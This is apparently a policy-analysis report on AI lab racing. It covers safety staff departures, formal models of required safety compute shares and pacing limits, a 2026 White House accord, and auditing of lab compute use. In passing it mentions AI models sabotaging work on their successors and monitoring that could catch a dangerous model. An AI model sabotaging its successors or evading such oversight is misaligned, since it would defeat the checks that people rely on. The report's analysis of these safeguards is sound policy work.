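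The effect of safety staff leaving a lab depends on what happens to their work. If half of Lab A's safety work stopped because people left, and its capabilities work continued, its odds of avoiding a disaster would fall by 29 percent. In the example above, that would lower its chance of avoiding one from 70 to 62 percent. To make up for this loss, the departures would have to lead to better research elsewhere, slower capabilities work at the lab, or political pressure for rules.

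Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said that both companies were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning that labs may be racing towards catastrophe. So the people who stay don't necessarily think the risk is low. Coxon's explanation for why they stay is close to fatalism. He said they accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can.

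Carlsmith thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology AI labs are building will destroy humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic will play an important part in that. He believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that the only good justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may do it anyway. He still thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, because its opportunities to do useful things outweigh its contribution to the AI race.

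He tests this by imagining the AI industry without Anthropic, and feels worse about that world. But he acknowledges that a proper comparison has to account for what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If its safety researchers were spread across other labs, governments and nonprofits, the world without Anthropic might have nearly as much safety research and one fewer competitor.

Carlsmith doesn't think the decision to work at a lab has to depend on the answer, because a person can do good at an organisation that does harm overall, as long as their own work pushes in a good direction. Someone who replied to his post thought he had overlooked the obvious alternative of working against the labs by campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith had already argued in the post that restraint and technical progress are both necessary, and that people inside a lab can help with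 restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

He also thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race and publish its alignment research for everyone. But he is wary of any argument that relies on the company crippling its own business. A reader of the post asked whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried to drop out. The reader believed that a trust controlled three of the company's five board seats in November 2024, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers first. The case for a safety-minded lab growing is weaker if it depends on the lab giving up that growth at the critical moment.

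### What "safety-conscious" means in a formal model

Jensen and colleagues study the closely related question of which of two competing labs an outsider should help with cheaper compute. In their illustrations, the favoured lab pays half what its rival pays. Their model has no fixed budgets, so cheaper compute is its closest equivalent to the money that lets a lab grow.

A lab in this model is safety-conscious if it believes that safety is hard to achieve, meaning that it has a low estimate of A, the productivity of safety work. It doesn't care more about the public than its rival does, and it has no policy of keeping a high safety share. Both labs want to win, and both lose equally from a disaster.

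This belief determines how much danger a lab thinks it is in. Suppose A is really 10 and a lab's choices give it 4-to-1 odds of avoiding disaster, which means a 20 percent chance of disaster. A lab that made the same choices but believed A was 100 would put its odds at 40 to 1 and its chance of disaster at 2.4 percent, so it would see little reason to spend more on safety.

In the main illustration, one lab correctly believes that A is 10 and the other overestimates it. If the second lab's estimate is high enough, helping the more cautious lab produces more overall safety than giving the same help to the less cautious one. If the estimate is only somewhat too high, helping the less cautious lab can be better.

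Jensen and colleagues give the intuition for this surprising second result in a similar case, where the labs differ in how bad they expect a disaster to be. The less cautious lab is more likely to cut safety under pressure. If the cautious lab gets help, the less cautious lab falls behind and cuts safety to stay competitive, and the cautious lab may not be able to spend enough to make up for it. If the less cautious lab gets the help instead, its lead relieves the pressure and it can afford more safety. The cautious lab falls behind but won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

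The same reasoning suggests why the result reverses when beliefs differ greatly. A lab that thinks safety is trivially easy will spend very little on it even with a comfortable lead. Easing the competitive pressure on that lab would do little to raise its safety spending, so helping it mainly makes it more likely to win.

These results support growth less strongly than they may seem to, because they compare helping one lab with helping the other. They don't show that helping the cautious lab is better than helping neither. In another illustration, where the labs differ in productivity and θ is high, helping neither was the safest choice. The result in favour of a much more cautious lab also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. It fails if each lab is a separate source of danger, which is closer to how METR assesses today's labs.

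The answer also depends on how "safety-conscious" is defined. If it means expecting a greater loss from a disaster, helping the less worried lab is better in many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried. They note that their reasoning wouldn't apply to a lab that cared purely about safety, since both labs in the model value safety only for what it does for them. All these findings come from solving the model for selected values, rather than from proofs.

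The model also doesn't let labs enter or leave the race, so it can't show what happens when careful people found a new lab. It covers displacement only partly, through the case where a rival falls so far behind that it can hardly compete. In the model, a lead that large makes the leading lab safe, whether or not it was the more cautious one to begin with.

### How different are real labs?

Outside ratings give a rough idea of how much the labs' practices differ, though nobody has measured their beliefs about A. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports the Future of Life Institute's 2026 scores for nine companies. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, while xAI scored 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33, all failing grades. Anthropic led in five of the six areas scored, and OpenAI led in risk assessment.

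If these scores reflect caution at all, the case for Anthropic's growth is clearest when Anthropic takes business from the lowest-scoring companies. But Zarkesh names OpenAI and Google as the companies it puts under pressure. The French company Mistral disputes the ratings. It told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, whose customers can add their own safety controls. It added that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

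A lab can also be more cautious than its rivals and still not cautious enough. Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith had the impression that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person there. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great to anyone who believes the problems are hard but solvable with its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. In the model, the true value of A could be lower than either lab believes. Both would then spend too little on safety, though the cautious lab would come closer to spending enough.

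### How to tell displacement from addition

Market share is the most visible evidence of displacement, but it is easy to misread. Suppose customers spend 100 units a year on AI, 10 of which go to Lab B. A few years later they spend 300, and 120 go to Lab B. Its share has risen from 10 to 40 percent, yet its rivals' revenue has doubled from 90 to 180. Whether Lab B displaced anyone depends on what its customers would have done without it. The rivals lost 120 units if those customers would have spent all of that money with them, and nothing if they wouldn't have bought AI at all.

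Rivals' budgets are better evidence because research can continue when sales disappoint, as long as investors will pay for it. The most useful figure would be the compute each rival uses for capabilities research, compared with what it had planned before Lab B grew. If rivals cut back their plans after losing customers, that would suggest Lab B had displaced some of their research, whereas if they raised more money and expanded their plans, that would suggest it had sped up the race.

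Anthropic's compute spending has been rising about fourfold a year, and OpenAI planned to roughly triple its own in 2026. OpenAI hasn't shrunk as Anthropic has grown, but we can't tell from these growth rates whether Anthropic's growth has made OpenAI smaller or larger than it would otherwise have been.

The timing of releases could help separate the two. If rivals tend to bring their launches forward or shorten their safety tests soon after a careful lab releases a strong model, the lab is probably adding pressure. Public release dates alone are weak evidence, because labs often work on similar improvements at the same time and may release them together by coincidence. Internal schedules from before and after a competitor's launch would be much stronger evidence.

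Anthropic's delayed training run offers a test of what happens when a safety-minded lab holds back. If its growth had been holding rivals back, they should gain customers and money while it waits, but if its growth had been speeding them up, they should feel less pressure and slow down. A slowdown would be hard to attribute to Anthropic's restraint alone, though. Bengio recalls that Altman and Amodei both gave speeches to the UN Security Council in autumn 2026 that were very similar to his own, which called for slowing down.

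## Would a required safety share lower risk, or must capabilities work be limited too?

When one lab holds back voluntarily, its rivals can use the time to catch up. A law could instead require every lab to spend a minimum share of its resources on safety, so that none gains an advantage by spending less. Gan's model of competing labs suggests that such a rule would lower risk, but that labs would undo part of the benefit by speeding up their capabilities research. In the model, if three racing labs each have to put 25 percent of their compute into safety, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. If they also coordinate on pace, it falls to about 4 percent. Both results depend on assumed inputs, and the benefit of the required share depends heavily on how much faster safety research goes with more compute.

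### Fixing the share, the amount or the pace

A rule can set the share of a lab's spending that goes to safety, the amount it spends on safety, or the pace of its capabilities work. Each rule would require very different changes from Labs A and B.

| Rule | Lab A (50 safety, 950 capabilities) | Lab B (20 safety, 30 capabilities) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 25% of the budget on safety | Must raise safety from 50 units to 250 | Already complies |
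| At least 50 units on safety | Already complies | Must spend its whole budget on safety |
| At most 500 units on capabilities | Must cut capabilities from 950 units to 500 | Already complies |

The minimum share makes Lab A do five times as much safety work, but still allows it 750 units of capabilities work, 25 times Lab B's amount. The minimum amount requires no change from Lab A and would end Lab B's capabilities research. Only the cap firmly limits capabilities work, but it doesn't make Lab A spend more on safety.

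The best-known proposal for a minimum share comes from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. As Gan notes, they called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute is less than a fifth of that, although the two aren't strictly comparable because a budget also includes salaries. Because the proposal sets only a share, a lab that doubled its research budget could also double its capabilities work.

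Limits on capabilities research have a similar weakness if they are set as shares of compute. In Gan's scenario, where compute doubles every six months, a lab that could use only 5 percent of its compute for capabilities research would have as much for that work after 20 months as 50 percent gave it at the start. A cap in chip-hours wouldn't loosen as compute grows, but models could still improve under it, because better methods get more out of the same chips.

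### Proposals to limit capabilities work

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, sets out four options for the US government. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making labs use all their compute to serve outside customers.

The second option sets two minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capabilities research. Most of the limit on capabilities research comes from the customer minimum, since a lab that only had to put 25 percent into safety could use the other 75 percent for capabilities. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that the safety research would also advance capabilities, by as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capabilities research would.

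Under the third option, a lab could not use an AI model in its research until some time, perhaps nine months, after the model finished training. This would slow progress most when each new model greatly speeds up research. It would also delay when a model could sabotage work on its successor.

The last option limits risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk at each company, and the government would set a ceiling on it. In the project's example with three companies, the ceiling averages roughly 1 percent a month. The project prefers this option if the government can carry it out well, because a fixed compute share provides most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak, when that time is worth less than it would be later. A risk ceiling also rewards a lab for choosing a safer design. However, it depends on the assessors' judgment. Companies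 would try to influence that judgment, and a government could use it to punish a company it disliked.

A monthly ceiling on risk also does little to limit total risk unless somebody limits the number of months. If three companies each had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42 percent over 18 months and 60 percent over 30.

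Dean and Larsen propose a milder shift than the AI Futures Project's minimum shares. In their November 2026 plan, an example company cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of its compute, counting customer work that feeds back into training, and uses about half of its compute to serve customers. If research speed rises with the square root of research compute, as in Gan's model, research would be 45 percent slower at any given date and level of capability. An 18-month takeoff would take about 25 months.

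Anthropic has moved towards limits on pace during 2026. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for safety testing, independent evaluation, strong security and government power to block dangerous deployments, with fines tied to a company's revenue. It proposes neither a safety share nor a limit on pace. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that investing in risk prevention wasn't enough, and that labs had to slow capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Amodei's November follow-up outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training and would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. That is a shorter version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month wait.

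### Who gives up the compute?

Gan uses the single-lab model to compare taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capabilities research. A regulator wants to minimize the probability of catastrophe, subject to two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

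The lab could take the extra compute for safety from customer services. The value of those services rises with the square root of the compute behind them, so the lab can cut their share of compute from 45 to about 35 percent before customers lose 11.5 percent of the value. This raises safety's share from 5 to nearly 15 percent. Capabilities research stays at 50 percent, so each new level of capability arrives on the same date as before.

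If the lab held safety at that share throughout, Gan's equations imply that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51 percent. In the milder case, where the probability starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Early safety research helps more because what researchers learn lowers all later hazard, and customers miss the compute less while models are still weak. Rules that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point under the same limit on lost services.

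In Gan's best plans, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute falls by at least 10 percent a month wherever no minimum or maximum constrains it, which is an argument against requiring a constant share. But that conclusion rests partly on the assumption that safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount. It also fits poorly with Cotton-Barratt's expectation that the need for safety work peaks once AI is somewhat better than people at research.

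### When capabilities research is the cheaper source

Moving compute from capabilities research to safety also slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous level of capability. Starting from the plan with a constant safety share of nearly 15 percent, moving a percentage point of compute from capabilities research to safety reduces cumulative hazard by 25 percent more than moving a point from customers does.

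Customers also pay for this, because better models reach them later. How much they lose depends on what happens to the research chips once the takeoff period ends:

- If all those chips can switch to serving customers, customers end up with 95 percent of the lab's compute. Delay is then expensive. A point taken from capabilities research costs them 68 percent more than a point taken from them directly, so it is cheaper to take compute from customers.
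- If none of the chips can switch, customers stay at 45 percent. A point taken from capabilities research then costs them 6 percent less, and also does more for safety.

The two sources are equally good when customers would end up with 63.5 percent of the compute. Anthropic's financial filing supports both cases, since in it Anthropic calls its compute a single pool but also warns that it could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

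Taking compute from capabilities research can also be a smaller sacrifice than taking it from customers under other conditions. Customers miss each further unit more as they lose compute, so a regulator willing to sacrifice a large part of their services should take some from research instead. Research also becomes the better source if it starts with more than about 64 percent of compute, because each percentage point removed then causes less delay. Anthropic appears to devote 73 percent of its compute spending to things other than serving paying customers. If nearly all of that goes to capabilities research, taking compute from research would sacrifice less even if every chip could later serve customers.

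Gan measures the burden of safety research by the services customers lose, and the model has no prices. A lab that cut services to make room for safety research would lose income it might have used to buy chips. Gan assumes that the lab's compute keeps growing anyway, because labs sign contracts for most of it years ahead. The model covers a single lab and represents rivals only as a deadline, so the fall from 75 to 51 percent doesn't account for how they might respond.

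### Racing labs speed up when safety improves

Gan's model of competing labs adds that response. Each of three labs must put the same share into safety and can divide the rest between capabilities research and serving customers as it likes. The third column below gives the risk if capabilities research had stayed at 50 percent. Gan doesn't report that column's 65 and 46 percent figures, but they follow from the model's equations.

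| Required safety share | Capabilities research when labs race | Risk if capabilities research stayed at 50% | Risk when labs race | Risk when labs coordinate on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Once researchers have made the models safer, an extra month of delay reduces risk by less, so racing labs are less willing to accept it. With a 25 percent safety share, they finish the takeoff period in about 16 months instead of 18 and lose about a quarter of the safety gain.

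The size of this response is probably exaggerated. With 25 percent of compute in safety and 75 percent in capabilities research, the labs have no compute left to serve customers. They accept this because Gan leaves out the money that customers pay during the takeoff period. Real labs need that income, so they would probably stop well short of 75 percent. Even if they didn't respond at all, the risk would be 46 percent, far above the 4 percent that coordination achieves.

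### How long could a limit last?

The very low figures for coordination depend on labs accepting a delay of years. With safety at 5 percent, the labs take 69 months to get through the takeoff period, more than four years longer than when they race. A rule that binds only American labs probably couldn't hold for that long. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American labs stopped, because Chinese labs learn a lot from American models and methods.

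Gan also considers a common rule that can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months. Under this rule, capabilities research gets 7.7 percent of compute. The next table compares this case with the others.

| | Safety at 5% | Safety at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 75% | 54% |
| Common limit, at most 12 months of delay | 47% | 16% |
| Common limit, no deadline | 6% | 4% |

The 16 percent figure, which Gan doesn't report, comes from the same equations, with capabilities research at 7.7 percent of compute and safety at 25 percent. That leaves two-thirds for customers.

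Either rule alone leaves the risk at around one half, with the year's delay doing slightly better, but together they lower it to about one in six. They work well together because safety knowledge is the rate of learning multiplied by the time spent learning:

| | Learning per month | Months | Safety knowledge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, safety at 5% | 0.086 | 18 | 1.6 |
| Racing, safety at 25% | 0.139 | 16 | 2.2 |
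| 12-month delay, safety at 5% | 0.086 | 30 | 2.6 |
| 12-month delay, safety at 25% | 0.139 | 30 | 4.2 |

An international agreement could allow a longer delay. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to work out joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and prepare ways to check compliance.

### The assumptions that matter most

The benefit of a required share depends mainly on how much safety researchers gain from extra compute. Gan's baseline assumes that only half of their learning speeds up with dedicated compute, in proportion to its square root, so five times as much safety compute makes them learn 1.6 times as fast.

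Suppose capabilities research stays at 50 percent while safety's share rises from 5 to 25 percent. The equations then give these probabilities of catastrophe:

| Part of safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | Risk with safety at 25% |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Half (Gan's baseline) | 46% |
| Nine tenths | 69% |

If Soares is right that the most important work has to happen in sequence, the last row is closest to the truth, and a required share would achieve little without more time. The first row is more plausible for known faults that AI agents can already look for ways to fix.

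The basic productivity of safety research matters just as much. If researchers learned 25 percent more from a month of it than Gan assumes, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept the same pace, but only to 66 percent once they sped up in response. If researchers learned 25 percent less, racing labs would put everything they could into capabilities research, and the risk would rise to 89 percent.

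Changing the overall level of danger affects the size of the numbers more than their order. If the race has a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the improvement is 21 percentage points instead of 69. The calibration fails in some cases, such as when the takeoff period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, because no strength of competition then leads labs to choose the 50 percent share for capabilities research that Gan assumes.

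### Could labs pace themselves?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can react to each other's speed, unlike Gan's labs. Each firm's capability rises at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed, g, that is below 1.

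Disaster is impossible while the more capable firm is below the threshold. Above it, the hazard depends on

distance = capability of the leading firm − safety threshold

and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Until then, a firm earns more when its own capability rises and less when its rival's does.

If the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which neither firm wants to change its plan. If the hazard is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to a safer pace. In between, both patterns are equilibria, and which one the firms follow depends on what each expects the other to do.

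Requiring more safety work would amount to raising g, the rate of safety progress. A higher g makes pacing an equilibrium in more cases and racing in fewer. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, racing remains an equilibrium if the hazard is mild enough, even when g is very close to 1.

The likely reason is that faster safety progress reduces both the danger of racing and the reward for it. Firms that race for ten months end up one month of full-speed progress above the threshold if g is 0.9, but only about three days above it if g is 0.99. Racing is less dangerous in the second case, but it also gains the firms less capability, so the balance between danger and reward can stay much the same. If two firms are level, neither can lower the hazard by slowing down alone, because the hazard depends on whichever firm is ahead.

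Both models therefore imply that more safety work may not end a race, but they differ on whether labs could end it by themselves. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge fails because every lab would gain by breaking it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see a rival speed up and do the same, so fear of starting a race can lead each firm to hold back.

That fear restrains firms less if they can hide what they have built. The longer a firm can keep a new capability secret, the larger the lead it can gain before its rival reacts. This supports regular disclosure. Armstrong and colleagues reached a result in favour of secrecy, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to keep an agreement going.

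### The White House accord

The most prominent agreement among American AI companies covers safety controls but doesn't limit the pace of AI development. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that it leaves room for federal legislation later.

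Gan describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including in cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator provides another check, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast the companies develop AI.

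Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. The audits could lower risk by getting labs to do more safety work. But even if the audits led every lab to raise safety's share to 25 percent, which the four layers don't call for, the risk in the model would still be 53.6 percent. If the audits made safety research more productive, labs would again speed up, which would cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

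This probably undervalues the audits. Gan's model doesn't include monitoring, which could catch a dangerous AI model before it did any harm. An auditor who found a serious fault might also slow the lab down by persuading its board to delay a release or a training run. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish what their auditors find, so competitors and the public may never learn that a lab had a reason to stop.

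Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Less than two weeks earlier, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race. Altman and Musk had both responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow down, but the accord their companies then signed contains no commitment to do so.

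Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each lab could still choose its own pace. Companies that tried to agree on a common pace could violate competition law. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

### Checking how labs use their chips

A compute limit works only if compliance can be checked. Dean and Larsen want each lab to keep a database of every job that runs on its chips. For each job, the database would record who started it, when it ran, the type of chip, the number of chip-hours, and the model and data involved. For customer jobs, it would also record whether the results were used in training.

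AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. An outside auditor would check the totals before or after the lab published them. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish the figures where false statements have legal consequences, such as in financial reports. Executives would then have a strong reason to make sure their staff got the figures right.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic method is reliable enough to enforce a slowdown, because companies would then have much more reason to get around it. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure, though this figure doesn't come from a trial.

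An error of that size matters more when the limit is strict. Suppose that it lets a lab use 6 percent of its compute for capabilities research without the auditor noticing, and that speed rises with the square root of research compute.

| Limit on capabilities research | Actual capabilities research | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Dean and Larsen's example) | 26% | 14% |
| 5% (AI Futures Project's minimum shares) | 11% | 48% |
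| 0.06% (best common rule for Gan's labs) | 6.06% | about tenfold |

Auditing of this quality could support Dean and Larsen's limit fairly well, but not the near-complete stop that produces the lowest risks in Gan's model.

A minimum share for serving users is easier to enforce than a minimum share for safety research. Gan notes that cloud companies can see whether a customer's chips are training a model or running a finished one. Telling safety research from capabilities research is much harder, because so much of the work serves both purposes.

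To avoid judging each experiment, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring labs to publish the code and results of any work that counts towards the safety minimum. A lab that used its safety compute for capabilities research would then be paying for research that all its competitors could use, so it would have little reason to try. Auditors would see the complete records and could approve limited exceptions, such as for code that revealed how a model was built, but they would make sure that any advance in capabilities became public.

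Publication can also hurt safety research, because a lab might refuse to use its best methods in experiments that its rivals could read. The experiments would then reveal less about the models that matter most. The project therefore suggests starting with a minimum of around 5 percent, low enough to do little damage if labs spent all of it on capabilities. The government would adjust the rules until the work was producing more safety than capability, and only then raise the minimum to around 25 percent.
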